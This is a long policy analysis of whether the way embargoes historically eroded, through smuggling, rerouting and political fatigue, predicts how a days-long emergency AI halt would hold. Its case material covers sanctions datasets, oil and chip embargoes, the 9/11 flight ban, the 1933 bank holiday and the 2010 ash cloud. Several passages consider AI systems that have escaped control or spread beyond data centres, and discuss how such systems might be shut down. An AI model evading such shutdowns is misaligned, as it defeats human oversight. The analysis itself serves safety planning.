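# Whether the Timescales on Which Embargoes Erode Apply to a Short Emergency Suspension of AI

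## What a short AI suspension is, and what it means for an embargo to decay

An embargo is a restriction that several states place on trade with a target country or in a particular good. A suspension of AI, or halt, is a temporary, coordinated stop to some AI activity: access to a model, the training of new models, or all use of certain chips. Both work only while enough parties comply. Embargoes tend to decay, meaning they lose their effect over time, even if no one formally lifts them. Much of this decay comes from defection, when a participant, or an outsider whose restraint is needed, does what the restriction forbids.

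Embargoes have usually decayed over months or years, while an emergency suspension of AI might have to hold for only days or weeks. This difference makes the embargo record hard to apply. The time an embargo takes to decay reflects the pace of trade, such as how long it takes to find a new supplier, charter a ship or set up a front company. An operator could restart a data centre without doing any of these things, so the fact that embargoes seldom collapse within two weeks may not mean that a two-week AI halt would be fairly safe. States have not yet carried out a coordinated AI halt, so there is no direct record to settle the matter.

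The emergencies in question are fairly specific. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which players acted as the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe smaller emergencies, in which a single data centre is running an AI system that has escaped control or that a malicious actor is using for a large cyberattack.

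### Three kinds of halt

The mildest halt is an access cut, in which the company that runs a model refuses requests from some or all users. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026, when the US government forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models. An access cut can be quick because few other parties need to cooperate. Its weakness is that users can move to a supplier the restriction does not cover. It also works only if the company has not released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because no company can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

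To stop training, every developer near the frontier has to agree to give up its training runs and believe that its rivals are doing the same. Barnett and colleagues separate restrictions on training from restrictions on post-training (further work on a model after its main training run) and on inference (running a finished model). The distinction matters in an emergency because, if the dangerous system already exists, a ban on training new ones does little about it.

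The same distinction affects how long a halt delays dangerous capabilities. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the main training run, of its next model by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect.

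Inspectors would have to verify a training halt mostly by visiting sites in person. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to inspecting data centres or restricting chips at the site level. They give their lowest readiness grade, which covers methods without working prototypes, to hardware features that would let chips verify their own location or enforce limits on their own use. Relying on visits is a problem for a ten-day halt, which could end before an inspector makes a second one.

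The most demanding halt shuts down chips so that an uncontrolled AI system cannot run on them. It requires action from everyone who holds enough chips to run the system, including firms and governments that are not party to any agreement. If the system is only in data centres, Barnett and colleagues consider the shutdown "relatively technically straightforward". If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether a shutdown is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the idea of an off switch: that people spot the danger in time, that it lies in components they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard.

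Suspensions may also be either small or large, with little in between. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into classes. The lowest disrupts at most a single data centre, the next covers whole computing clusters, cloud regions and networks, and the highest shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, causing catastrophic harm. Gruetzemacher doubts that an incident would ever call for closing just two or three data centres, since one that spreads beyond a single data centre probably involves many systems or many copies. A chip shutdown that needs international help would therefore be large from the start and would depend on many parties at once.

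### Three dates on which a restriction can fail

People who say that an embargo "failed after two years" may mean any of three dates. The first breach is the date of the first known violation. Material leakage begins when violations grow large enough to defeat the restriction's purpose. The formal end is the day the restriction lapses or whoever imposed it lifts it. These dates can be years apart, and a restriction can formally end without any material leakage.

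US controls on the sale of AI chips to China show the gap between an embargo's first breach and its failure. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging Washington to keep such chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, which suggests that some chips were getting through. Yet in a December post quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei counted on export controls, together with tighter laboratory security and action against the copying of models, to slow China down enough for democracies to go more slowly themselves. On that view the controls still work despite the breach, because their purpose is to slow a rival down.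 If the purpose were to deny China every advanced chip, the same smuggling would count as failure.

An embargo can still work when a few suppliers defect, but a halt on an AI system that needs only one site may fail if a single operator does. Suppose that a hundred equal-sized suppliers join an embargo, and that each has a 1% chance of defecting in a given period. On average, the target still goes without 99% of the trade. Now suppose that a hundred data-centre operators have to keep their chips off, each with the same independent 1% chance of defecting. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one site is running.

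The sum assumes that operators decide independently. If they tend to defect together, the chance that all of them comply is higher for the same average compliance. The system would also have to get onto the site that stayed on, and it might be easier to find and disconnect once confined there. A first breach therefore doesn't always defeat a chip shutdown, but it can, whereas it rarely defeats an embargo.

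Under a training stop, a single covert run is a breach, but again the breach becomes material only later, when the defector reaches the level at which the leader stopped. The time this takes is the defector's catch-up time. The compliant parties have a response window, the time in which they can still respond effectively to a secret advance. If they discover the run within that window, the breach may do them little harm.

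| Halt | Who has to act | First breach | Material leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting access to a model | The company that runs it and any cloud hosts | A blocked user gets in, for instance through a reseller | Enough users get in, or switch to an equally capable model, to make the cut pointless |
| Stopping training | Every developer near the frontier, and their governments | One developer starts a covert run | The defector catches up with the leader |
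| Shutting down chips | Everyone with enough chips to run the system | One site stays on or restarts | Possibly the same moment |

### How long a short halt lasts

Whether a halt is short depends on what ends it. Gruetzemacher contrasts circuit breakers with escalatory measures. Circuit breakers are automatic stops that operators can reset quickly, like the rule that halts US stock trading when prices fall too fast. They suit accidents, in which AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them and the trouble stops once someone breaks the connection. Escalatory measures suit a system that actively works against its operators. Officials impose them deliberately and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

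Only the circuit breaker is inherently short. An escalatory halt lasts as long as verification takes, and Gruetzemacher, who offers a framework but no data on past incidents, doesn't estimate how long that would be. Lifting the measures too early "essentially resets the clock" to the conditions before the halt. A government could announce a two-week shutdown and find on the thirteenth day that nobody can tell whether the system is gone. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing computers back in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis, which would provide an option between lifting the halt and extending it, but part of the halt would then continue past its announced end.

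### Positions on pausing AI in late 2026

The public argument is mostly about much longer pauses. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote, in a passage that Lifland quotes, that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he posted that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". According to International Business Times, he thought such a pause very unlikely, doubted most of all that it would last, and saw a global slowdown as more realistic. *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne, adds that he hoped to gain at least an extra year or two for safety research. He was doubting that a pause on that scale would last, so his remarks don't show what he would expect of a two-week halt.

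Lifland wants to act sooner and go further. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under its proposal, if the talks fail and China seems set on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take "many years of slowdown", far longer than the American lead over China, and that a purely domestic pause therefore cannot be enough.

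Beijing has neither accepted nor refused a pause. Its first reply to Amodei's September essay was hostile. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun on "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A day later Guo spoke of "true multilateralism" and of safeguards to stop AI getting out of control, as Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) records. On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked whether China would agree to a verifiable pause. The ministry's Mao Ning answered that China had noted the remarks and supported discussion at the United Nations, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026). Her wording closely follows Guo's in September, so it is weak evidence that China's position has changed. President Trump has rejected the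 calls to pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an advantage, as The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports.

States that impose an ordinary embargo expect the target to resist, but a global AI halt would need the cooperation of China, the target of US chip controls. In September, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the Chinese side of this to the Associated Press: if Washington restricts China's computing power and also wants its help on safety, what would that help look like? Sceptics think a halt would need even wider cooperation. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) repeats the group's earlier argument that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply.

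Emergency planning is a separate line of work that gets less attention. Chatham House, the London policy institute, favours protocols that international bodies can activate in a crisis without waiting for states to agree, and suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements as a model. In China, a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a broad consensus emerging that the country should prepare for AI emergencies. A government unwilling to accept a two-year pause might still agree to a ten-day stop during an attack.

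### Three rival answers

A short halt may end before it has had much time to decay. The hazard rate, which is the chance that a restriction fails in the next short interval given that it has held so far, makes this precise. Suppose half of all embargoes fail within a year, at a constant hazard rate. The chance that an embargo fails in its first fourteen days is then 1 − 2^(−14/365), or 2.6%. If AI halts behave the same way, decay would be a minor concern for their planners.

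One objection is that this is far too optimistic, because computing restarts faster than trade reroutes. If everything in the same hypothetical regime happens thirty times faster, the chance of failure within fourteen days rises to 55%. Assuming a constant failure rate may also make a halt look safer than it is, because the risk could be highest in the first hours, when some operators have not yet received the order and others have not decided whether to obey it. If a single site restarting is enough for the suspension to fail, the relevant date in the embargo record is the first breach, which comes earlier than the collapse that historians usually remember.

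A third view is that the embargo record is of little use for predicting the first two weeks of a halt, but very useful for predicting what happens if the halt overruns. If the hypothetical halt lasted six months instead of fourteen days, its chance of failure would rise from 2.6% to 29%, even at the slow, trade-like rate. By then, defectors would have had time to find suppliers, and governments to tire of the cost. This view depends on how often emergency halts overrun, which for an escalatory halt depends on how long it takes to verify that the threat has gone.

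## How quickly past embargoes leaked and how long they lasted

Researchers have measured how long hundreds of embargoes lasted, but nearly always in years, and usually only up to the date when a government lifted the restriction. Someone planning a two-week halt needs to know, to within a few days, when past embargoes were first breached and when leakage became significant. The published averages show which conditions go with long or short restrictions, but they are much less informative about a period of two weeks.

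### What the duration statistics measure

Most of this research covers sanctions, which include embargoes as well as aid cuts, asset freezes and travel bans on officials. The country that imposes sanctions is called the sender, and the country it wants to influence is called the target.

The best-known figures come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had several targets or phases, so there are 204 observations in total. The book dates each episode from the first official threat or recorded measure, even if the sender kept it secret, until the sender or the target changes policy significantly or the campaign "simply withers away". On this definition, successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.4.

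Hufbauer and colleagues calculate these lengths by subtracting the starting year from the ending year, ignoring the months and setting a minimum of one year. An embargo that ran from January 1990 to December 1991 would count as one year, and so would an embargo that collapsed in three days. They record the 1973 Arab oil embargo and the embargo on Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War as one year each, though both lasted about five months. No statistical method can recover what happened in the first two weeks of an embargo from lengths recorded this way.

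In the same dataset, sanctions that work tend to work early. Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2012), in *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions*, found that among episodes since 1945, 41% of successes ended in under a year, against 17% of failures. Another 14% of successes came in the second year, for a total of 55% within two years. If about a third of all episodes succeed, as Hufbauer and colleagues estimate, then roughly a quarter of all episodes end in the first year, and more than half of those end because the target gave in.

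That matters for reading the averages, because an embargo that ends when the target complies hasn't decayed. Counting every early ending as a collapse overestimates how often embargoes fail early. Formal end dates can also make embargoes look more durable than they are, since an embargo can stop working but stay in force for decades. According to *Easier In Than Out*, a 2019 study by Grauvogel and Attia of GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, the European Union's arms embargo on China has been in place since 1989 but has practically no effect on arms sales. In a dataset of formal endings, it counts as one of the most durable restrictions in the world.

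A long duration can be a sign that an embargo is leaking. Hufbauer and colleagues use the term "black knight" for a major power that helps a target offset the cost of sanctions. Episodes with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with under six for those without one. They think that long-running sanctions attract helpers and that the help prolongs the sanctions, because the governments imposing them dislike admitting failure. *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Early 2015), the introduction to a book on how third countries undermine sanctions, also reports that failed US sanctions efforts last almost nine years on average.

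Other studies relate how long sanctions last to the political systems of the states involved. Bolks and Al-Sowayel argued in 2000 that autocracies resist sanctions better and so make them last longer, according to a student literature review by Wilbourne. McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, analysed 272 observations of 47 sanction events. They found that a change of leader in a nondemocratic state, whether sender or target, was strongly related to the end of sanctions, while a change of leader in a democracy was unrelated to it. The average of nearly six observations per event suggests that they observed each event about once a year.

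In *Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023 from the largest collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base. Senders lifted many sanctions soon after imposing them, but 5.4% of those from the 1950s are still in place. Among sanctions that have ended, those from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average and those from the 2010s lasted 2.7. Part of this difference is probably because recent sanctions have had less time to run. One that began in 2015 and had ended by 2023 can have lasted at most about eight years, while one from 1955 could have lasted almost seventy.

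Few of these cases resemble a shutdown of supply. Felbermayr and colleagues report that about 80% of the sanction regimes in force in 2023 did not restrict trade, and that complete trade bans have become extremely rare. Senders are also least likely to lift financial and travel sanctions, possibly because these cost them so little. The average durations in the database therefore mostly describe measures that are cheap to maintain, unlike a halt to a large industry.

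Caetano, Galego and Caleiro (2023) used the same database to estimate separate hazard rates for two kinds of ending, compliance by the target and capitulation by the sender. According to Felbermayr and colleagues' summary, targets were more likely to comply with financial and military sanctions than with trade sanctions, and senders were more likely to capitulate on trade and travel sanctions. Capitulation is the more relevant outcome for an embargo, and this is the only one of the studies designed to isolate it. But capitulation is a formal act that may come long after goods have started getting through.

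| Study | Sample | Time unit | What the researchers track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 174 cases, 1914–2000 | Whole years, minimum one | Policy change or the end of the campaign |
| McGillivray and Stam | 47 events | Probably years | End of the sanctions |
| GIGA | 292 cases since 1990 | Years | Formal removal |
| Felbermayr and colleagues | 1,547 cases, 1950–2023 | Years | Formal end and officially stated outcome |
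| Dizaji and van Bergeijk's model of Iran | 48 yearly observations, 1961–2008 | Years | Economic and political effect |

Only the Iranian model in the last row tracks a restriction's effect over time, and it covers one country in yearly steps.

### What a median life implies about the first fortnight

Even a perfect record of how long embargoes last would leave the first two weeks open if it gave only the average or the median. The missing information is how the hazard rate changes with time. The Weibull distribution, a standard formula for lifetimes, makes this easy to see. If m is the median life, the chance of failure by time t is

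1 − 2^(−(t/m)^k)

where k, the shape, controls the timing. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. Below 1, the risk is highest at the start and then falls, as with a machine that either breaks on its first day or runs for years. Above 1, the risk starts near zero and grows, as with a part that wears out.

The following figures are illustrative. They assume three kinds of embargo, each with a median life of two years.

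| Time since the start | Front-loaded risk (k = 0.5) | Constant risk (k = 1) | Rising risk (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.5% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 14 days | 9% | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| 90 days | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| 2 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In all three cases, half of the embargoes fail within two years, so that figure alone can't distinguish them. But the chance of failure within 14 days is more than 300 times higher in the front-loaded case than in the rising one.

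In Dizaji and van Bergeijk's figures, 17% of the failed episodes ended within a year and 38% within three. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape parameter of roughly 0.86, which means that episodes became slightly less likely to end the longer they lasted. The curve puts about 1% of the failures in the first 14 days. That figure is a long extrapolation, from one year down to two weeks, and it relies on durations that were probably rounded to whole years. It also concerns the date on which senders gave up.

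Leakage could follow a different curve from formal endings. Senders may abandon an embargo early because they never meant it seriously, which would concentrate those endings near the start. Smugglers need time to find routes and partners, so the risk of material leakage in physical trade probably starts low and rises. Only case histories can test that, because they give at least approximate dates for breaches.

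### Five embargoes in their first 90 days

The five cases in the table below differ in goods, decade and number of participants. Only the official acts have exact dates. The dates of breaches and leakage are approximate because smuggling starts in secret. What counts as material leakage is also partly a matter of judgement.

| Embargo and day 0 | First breach | Material leakage | Formal end |
|---|---|---|---|
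| Arab oil to the United States, 20 October 1973 | From the start: Iraq stayed out of the production cuts | Within weeks for the ban on the US; production cuts still effective at day 90 | 18 March 1974, day 149 |
| Oil to Rhodesia, 17 December 1965 | By early February 1966, about day 50 | Spring 1966, around day 90 or soon after | December 1979 |
| Trade with Iraq, 6 August 1990 | August 1990: oil by lorry to Jordan | Not in the first 90 days; serious by the late 1990s | 22 May 2003 |
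| Chips to Russia, 24 February 2022 | Probably spring 2022 | Around autumn 2022 | None in the first three years |
| AI chips to China, 7 October 2022 | Unknown; dealers in Shenzhen had banned chips by mid-2023 | Arguably from day 31, through a legal substitute | None in the first three years |

The Arab oil embargo combined two restrictions, only one of which was easy to evade. On 17 October 1973 Arab producers agreed to cut output by 5% a month, and three days later Saudi Arabia stopped shipments to the United States. International oil companies could get round the shipment ban by sending Arab oil elsewhere and supplying the United States from non-Arab producers. Rerouting oil could not make up for the cut in production, however. By December Arab output was about five million barrels a day below its level in early October, and every importer felt the shortage. Hufbauer and colleagues rate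 the embargo a narrow success.

The white-minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain in November 1965. Britain banned oil sales the next month, and in January Prime Minister Harold Wilson predicted that sanctions might end the rebellion within weeks rather than months. Most of Rhodesia's oil came by sea to Beira in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique and then by pipeline to an inland refinery. The tankers stopped, the refinery closed and the government rationed petrol. But by early February, lorries were bringing fuel across the border from South Africa, which had refused to join the embargo. The Royal Navy began patrolling off Beira in March, after the overland route had opened. Hufbauer and colleagues classify the wider sanctions as a success after 14 years, so their success scores don't measure how fast the oil embargo leaked.

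Iraq is the strongest example of an embargo that held from the start. The United Nations imposed it on 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion of Kuwait, and van Bergeijk (2019) calls it "almost watertight". This was possible because Iraq exported most of its oil through pipelines across Turkey and Saudi Arabia, which both governments shut within days, while foreign warships watched the Gulf. Lorries still carried small amounts of oil to Jordan. In early December, about four months in, the director of the CIA told Congress that the embargo had stopped more than 90% of Iraq's imports and 97% of its exports. Hufbauer and colleagues consider this degree of participation a rare exception and attribute it to the invasion of a sovereign state and the threat to world oil supplies. Even this coalition weakened after the war and "by 1999 showed major tears".

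The chip embargo on Russia leaked faster than the one on Iraq, but the leak still took months to develop. The United States and its allies announced their controls on the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. About 33 days later, at the end of March 2022, Russia legalised "parallel imports", which let traders bring in foreign goods without the maker's consent, but chip imports took longer to recover. In late June the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said worldwide chip exports to Russia had fallen by about 90%. By the autumn, dealers in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey and elsewhere had restored much of the supply, often at higher prices. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data in spring 2022, so analysts have to reconstruct the monthly pattern from other countries' records.

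US controls on AI chips for China lost part of their effect through legal sales. The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. On 7 November, 31 days later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its banned A100 with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 was still close enough to the A100 to be useful for training large models. The 31-day figure slightly understates how long Nvidia took, since a government letter had told the company to stop selling the A100 to China in late August, about ten weeks before the confirmation. Washington closed the gap in the rule in October 2023. Smuggling separately created a stock of chips that does not appear in any register.

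None of the five embargoes shows clear material leakage in its first 14 days. This is mildly reassuring, but five famous cases are a poor sample. If one in four embargoes had such leakage, a random set of five would still show none about 24% of the time. Two of the five also had breaches in their first month, which would be more worrying for a restriction that a single breach can defeat.

### Finding a route and someone to run it

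In physical trade, the quickest leaks use connections that already exist. Early describes an unusually well-documented case from 2012. That spring, the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the messaging network that most banks use for international payments. Iran was selling natural gas to Turkey for lira that it could no longer bring home, so Iranians used the lira to buy gold. Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. After the trade attracted bad publicity, the traders moved it to Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates. Turkish gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August.

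The new route thus replaced the old one within about a month. It also relied entirely on moving physical gold. Emirati rules let a traveller bring in up to 50 kilograms, so couriers carried the gold in their hand luggage. In August, $1.45 billion of it passed through the customs office at the passenger lounge of Istanbul's Ataturk airport. Turkey shipped 36 tons to the Emirates that month, which would take at least 700 trips at 50 kilograms each.

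Dubai could absorb this traffic because it had been helping Iran get around sanctions for about thirty years. More than 8,000 Iranian-owned businesses operated there, and over 200 ships left for Iran every day. The traders only had to redirect business to people they already knew. Russian chip buyers had to find distributors, set up companies and arrange payment, which helps explain why they needed months. A switch like the gold traders' is the better guide to how fast a leak can grow, while the Russian case better indicates how long it takes when buyers first have to build much of the network.

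Early distinguishes helpers who want profit from those who want to defeat the sanctions for political reasons. Private firms provide most of the for-profit help through trade, and their governments often let them. Political help comes as aid, such as Soviet support for Cuba, and is rarer because it costs the helper money. Alliances offer less protection than one might expect. Helpers have included the Emirates, which had a military alliance with the United States, and Turkey, which belonged to NATO. Some of the trade is legal, so an enforcement agency may have nobody to prosecute.

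Bulk goods can find new buyers on a much larger scale, though more slowly. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that China and India took close to 75% of Russia's crude oil exports in the first quarter of 2023, up from 26% in 2021. European buyers had almost disappeared. The switch required tankers, insurance, ports and refineries able to handle Russian crude. In all these cases, the routes and intermediaries moved a physical object across a border, and the time this took helped the embargo hold in its first weeks.

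### Stockpiles and adjustment

Dizaji and van Bergeijk offer an economic reason why embargoes weaken. If a complete embargo suddenly begins against a country that specialises in oil and imports most of its food, the country has oil wells but too few farms. Its people can consume only what it already produces, so they are worse off than if the country had never traded. Over time, workers and capital move from oil into farming, and living standards partly recover.

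In the usual textbook version, the target gives in if U_F > U_A + U_NC, where U_F is its welfare under free trade, U_A is its welfare without trade once the economy has adjusted, and U_NC is the value it places on continuing whatever the sender objects to. All three are fixed, so an embargo works at once or never. Dizaji and van Bergeijk add the transition from free trade to the adjusted economy. The target's loss is greatest at first and shrinks as its economy adjusts. The reward for giving in also shrinks, because an economy that has built farms would bear the cost of reversing that change. Both effects make compliance less likely over time.

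Dizaji and Bergeijk tested the idea on Iran by treating an oil boycott as a sudden fall in oil income and estimating how the economy and political system had responded to such falls in the past. The later journal version, *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (2013), found that lost oil income pushed Iran towards democracy, but that the effect was significant only in the first two years and turned negative after six to seven. The study measures a shift in the political system, whereas the main aim of the sanctions was to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The timing still gives an estimate of how slowly a whole economy adapts. Felbermayr and colleagues mention that trade sanctions raised Iranian output in some agricultural sectors by as much as 30%, an increase that farmers could not achieve in two weeks.

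Stockpiles complicate the claim that an embargo hurts most on its first day. They delay the effect, and a short embargo may end before the effect arrives. In 1973, tankers that had left the Gulf before the embargo were still arriving in American ports weeks later. Rhodesia stretched its reserves by rationing. A country with a month's supply of oil in storage could get through a two-week embargo with little inconvenience, but the same reserve would hardly matter over two years. Long-run statistics therefore barely reflect this weakness of short embargoes. Stocks depend on earlier physical deliveries, but using them requires no further shipments across a border.

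### Political fatigue

Governments also give up because a restriction costs them more than they expected, which researchers call sanctions fatigue. According to GIGA, the domestic costs attract more attention over time, while the willingness to forgo business for political reasons fades. After the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, for example, American business associations lobbied against continuing US sanctions on China. Hufbauer and colleagues add that support fades faster in a coalition, since its members seldom care equally about the aim. They therefore advise imposing sanctions quickly and at full strength, but acknowledge that a broad coalition takes time to assemble.

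Ineffective restrictions also persist for other political reasons. Senders have already absorbed some of the losses and don't want to look defeated, and often they aren't required to reconsider. GIGA found expiry dates in only 5% of US sanctions decisions and provisions for review in around 10%. A change of government can lead to restrictions being lifted. In 2009 the new Obama administration lifted sanctions on 44 countries that had refused to exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court, more than six years after the Bush administration imposed them. Coalition members also tend to lift sanctions at different times. Where several senders had sanctioned the same country, they lifted their measures in the same year in less than a third of cases.

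These examples unfolded over years because the costs were modest and thinly spread. When costs are high, political fatigue can set in much sooner. On 25 December 1973, day 66 of the embargo on the United States, Arab oil ministers agreed to ease their production cuts from January, although the embargo itself remained in place until March. They needed no new shipping route or intermediary. Of the causes that eroded past embargoes, political fatigue depends least on the movement of goods, and a government can change its mind without waiting for goods to move.

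## Emergency halts in other fields that lasted days or weeks

Governments have stopped air travel and banking within hours, and scientists have agreed among themselves to postpone experiments they thought dangerous. These halts resemble an emergency suspension of AI more closely than embargoes do, because most began as short measures and people could comply, or stop complying, almost at once. Of the eight well-known cases compared here, governments ordered five, and in the other three the scientists or states involved restrained themselves.

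### Two halts under a single authority

On 11 September 2001, after hijackers crashed airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. Dwyre (2021), in *Shutting Down the Sky*, reports that more than 4,500 aircraft were in the air and that the sky was clear by 12:16 p.m., about two and a half hours after the order. But a chronology in the trade magazine AIN (2007) puts the last civilian landing at 2:07 p.m., and a second article in AIN (2007) gives two official counts, 4,546 and 4,873 aircraft. By either account of the timing, pilots complied within five hours.

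They were quick partly because controllers could see the aircraft on radar and an airliner has to land before its fuel runs out. A data centre can keep running as long as it has power.

Pressure to lift the ban began two days after the attacks. On 13 September the transport secretary, Norman Mineta, announced that private aircraft could fly again, then withdrew the permission because the FBI and CIA objected. The business aviation lobby asked its members to protest by letter and telephone. The large airlines wanted money, and their trade association estimated that four days without flights had cost them $1.36 billion, as the trade journalist Warwick reported. On 22 September the president signed an act giving the industry $5 billion in compensation, according to *Financial Management* (2001), a letter from the congressional auditors at GAO.

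The FAA let flights resume at each airport once the airport reported that it had put new security measures in place. On 13 September the first list had 52 airports, and within three hours it had at least 200. By 4:30 that afternoon, 250 commercial aircraft were in the air. A week after the attacks, most private pilots who flew by sight still could not take off, and Washington's Reagan National Airport was closed indefinitely.

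A single authority also ordered the 1933 bank holiday, which shut every bank in the United States for a week, but only after the states had tried separately and failed. On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to save one in Detroit. Silber (2009) argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that this set off the panic it was supposed to prevent, because depositors elsewhere took it as proof that banks were unsafe. Between 8 February and 8 March the cash held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, or about a third. By 4 March all 48 states had restricted their banks in some way, but the restrictions varied widely. At least two banks in New York City stayed open through the state's own holiday.

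President Roosevelt took office that day. On Sunday 5 March he suspended all banking for four days, starting on Monday, and on Thursday he extended the closure by three more days. The public accepted both announcements calmly. Every bank was shut, so nobody could gain by hurrying to one that was still open. Banks reopened in stages from 13 March, starting with those in the largest financial centres, and by the end of the month people had returned two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn since early February.

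Roosevelt told the country that only sound banks would reopen, but officials could not have examined thousands of banks in a week. Silber attributes the return of confidence to a law that Congress passed on 9 March, which let the Federal Reserve print currency against any asset a bank held, so that the government was in effect guaranteeing every deposit in a reopened bank. Other economic historians give more weight to the fall of the dollar later that spring. Silber replies that share prices rose by 15% on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure. Dighe, in *Saving Private Capitalism*, looks more closely at the review of the banks and how much it helped to restore confidence.

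If Silber is right, the bank holiday ended with a government guarantee of deposits, before regulators had finished checking the banks. About 4,200 banks were still closed in mid-April. A believable guarantee can stop a bank run because runs depend on what depositors expect, but it would have no effect on an AI system that was still running somewhere.

### The ash cloud of April 2010

When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted on 14 April 2010, international guidance was that pilots should avoid any ash, so air traffic controllers in one country after another refused to clear flights. According to FlightGlobal, the closures reached the centre of Europe within 48 hours of the first warning and eventually included some 300 airports in more than 20 countries. At the peak, on 17 and 18 April, traffic was down by 79%.

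The British part of the closure is the best documented, thanks to a daily log in *A history of ash and aviation*, published by the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA).

| Day | Regulators and controllers | Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 15 April | UK controllers stop handling commercial flights in the ash from noon, at first until 6 p.m. | Begin cancelling flights |
| Friday 16 April | The CAA starts calls with almost 100 organisations on whether thin ash is safe | Cancel 16,000 of Europe's usual 28,000 daily flights |
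| Saturday 17 April | See no prospect of reopening | Lufthansa moves ten aircraft at low altitude; the head of Air Berlin says there is no risk |
| Sunday 18 April | Engine makers ask the CAA for more data | KLM, Air France and British Airways make test flights |
| Monday 19 April | European ministers agree to sort airspace into three bands by ash density | The industry's trade body attacks governments |
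| Tuesday 20 April | The CAA accepts up to 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre and reopens UK airspace at 10 p.m. | British Airways sends 26 long-haul flights towards London |

The airlines' first public attack thus came two days after British airspace closed. By the Monday they had organised their lobbying. In a speech that day, the head of the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2010) complained that governments had closed airspace on the basis of a theoretical model, with "no risk assessment", and had taken five days to arrange a conference call of ministers. He estimated lost revenue at $200 million a day or more. Two days later IATA (2010) doubled the figure to $400 million a day for 17 to 19 April and estimated the total at over $1.7 billion. It also asked governments for compensation, citing the $5 billion that American airlines had received after 2001.

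The test flights were weaker evidence of safety than the airlines suggested. WBUR (2010) reported that most of the flights by Air France, Lufthansa and Austrian Airlines stayed below the altitudes where the ash was densest. On 15 April, Finnish fighter jets had flown into the ash cloud, and molten glass badly damaged one of their engines.

Accounts differ about the last day of the closure. British Airways' chief executive, Willie Walsh, sent the 26 aircraft while British airspace was still shut. Fox News quoted a passenger from Vancouver whose plane had circled for about two hours before landing. TIME reported speculation that Walsh was daring the government to turn away jumbo jets full of stranded travellers. The transport secretary, Lord Adonis, denied that pressure from airlines had played any part, and the CAA said the flights were nothing unusual. Travel Weekly reported that at least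 one of them had to divert to Brussels, so controllers were still enforcing the ban. Insurance Times' *Aircraft and engine makers changed safety advice* attributes the reopening to manufacturers giving up their zero-tolerance rule.

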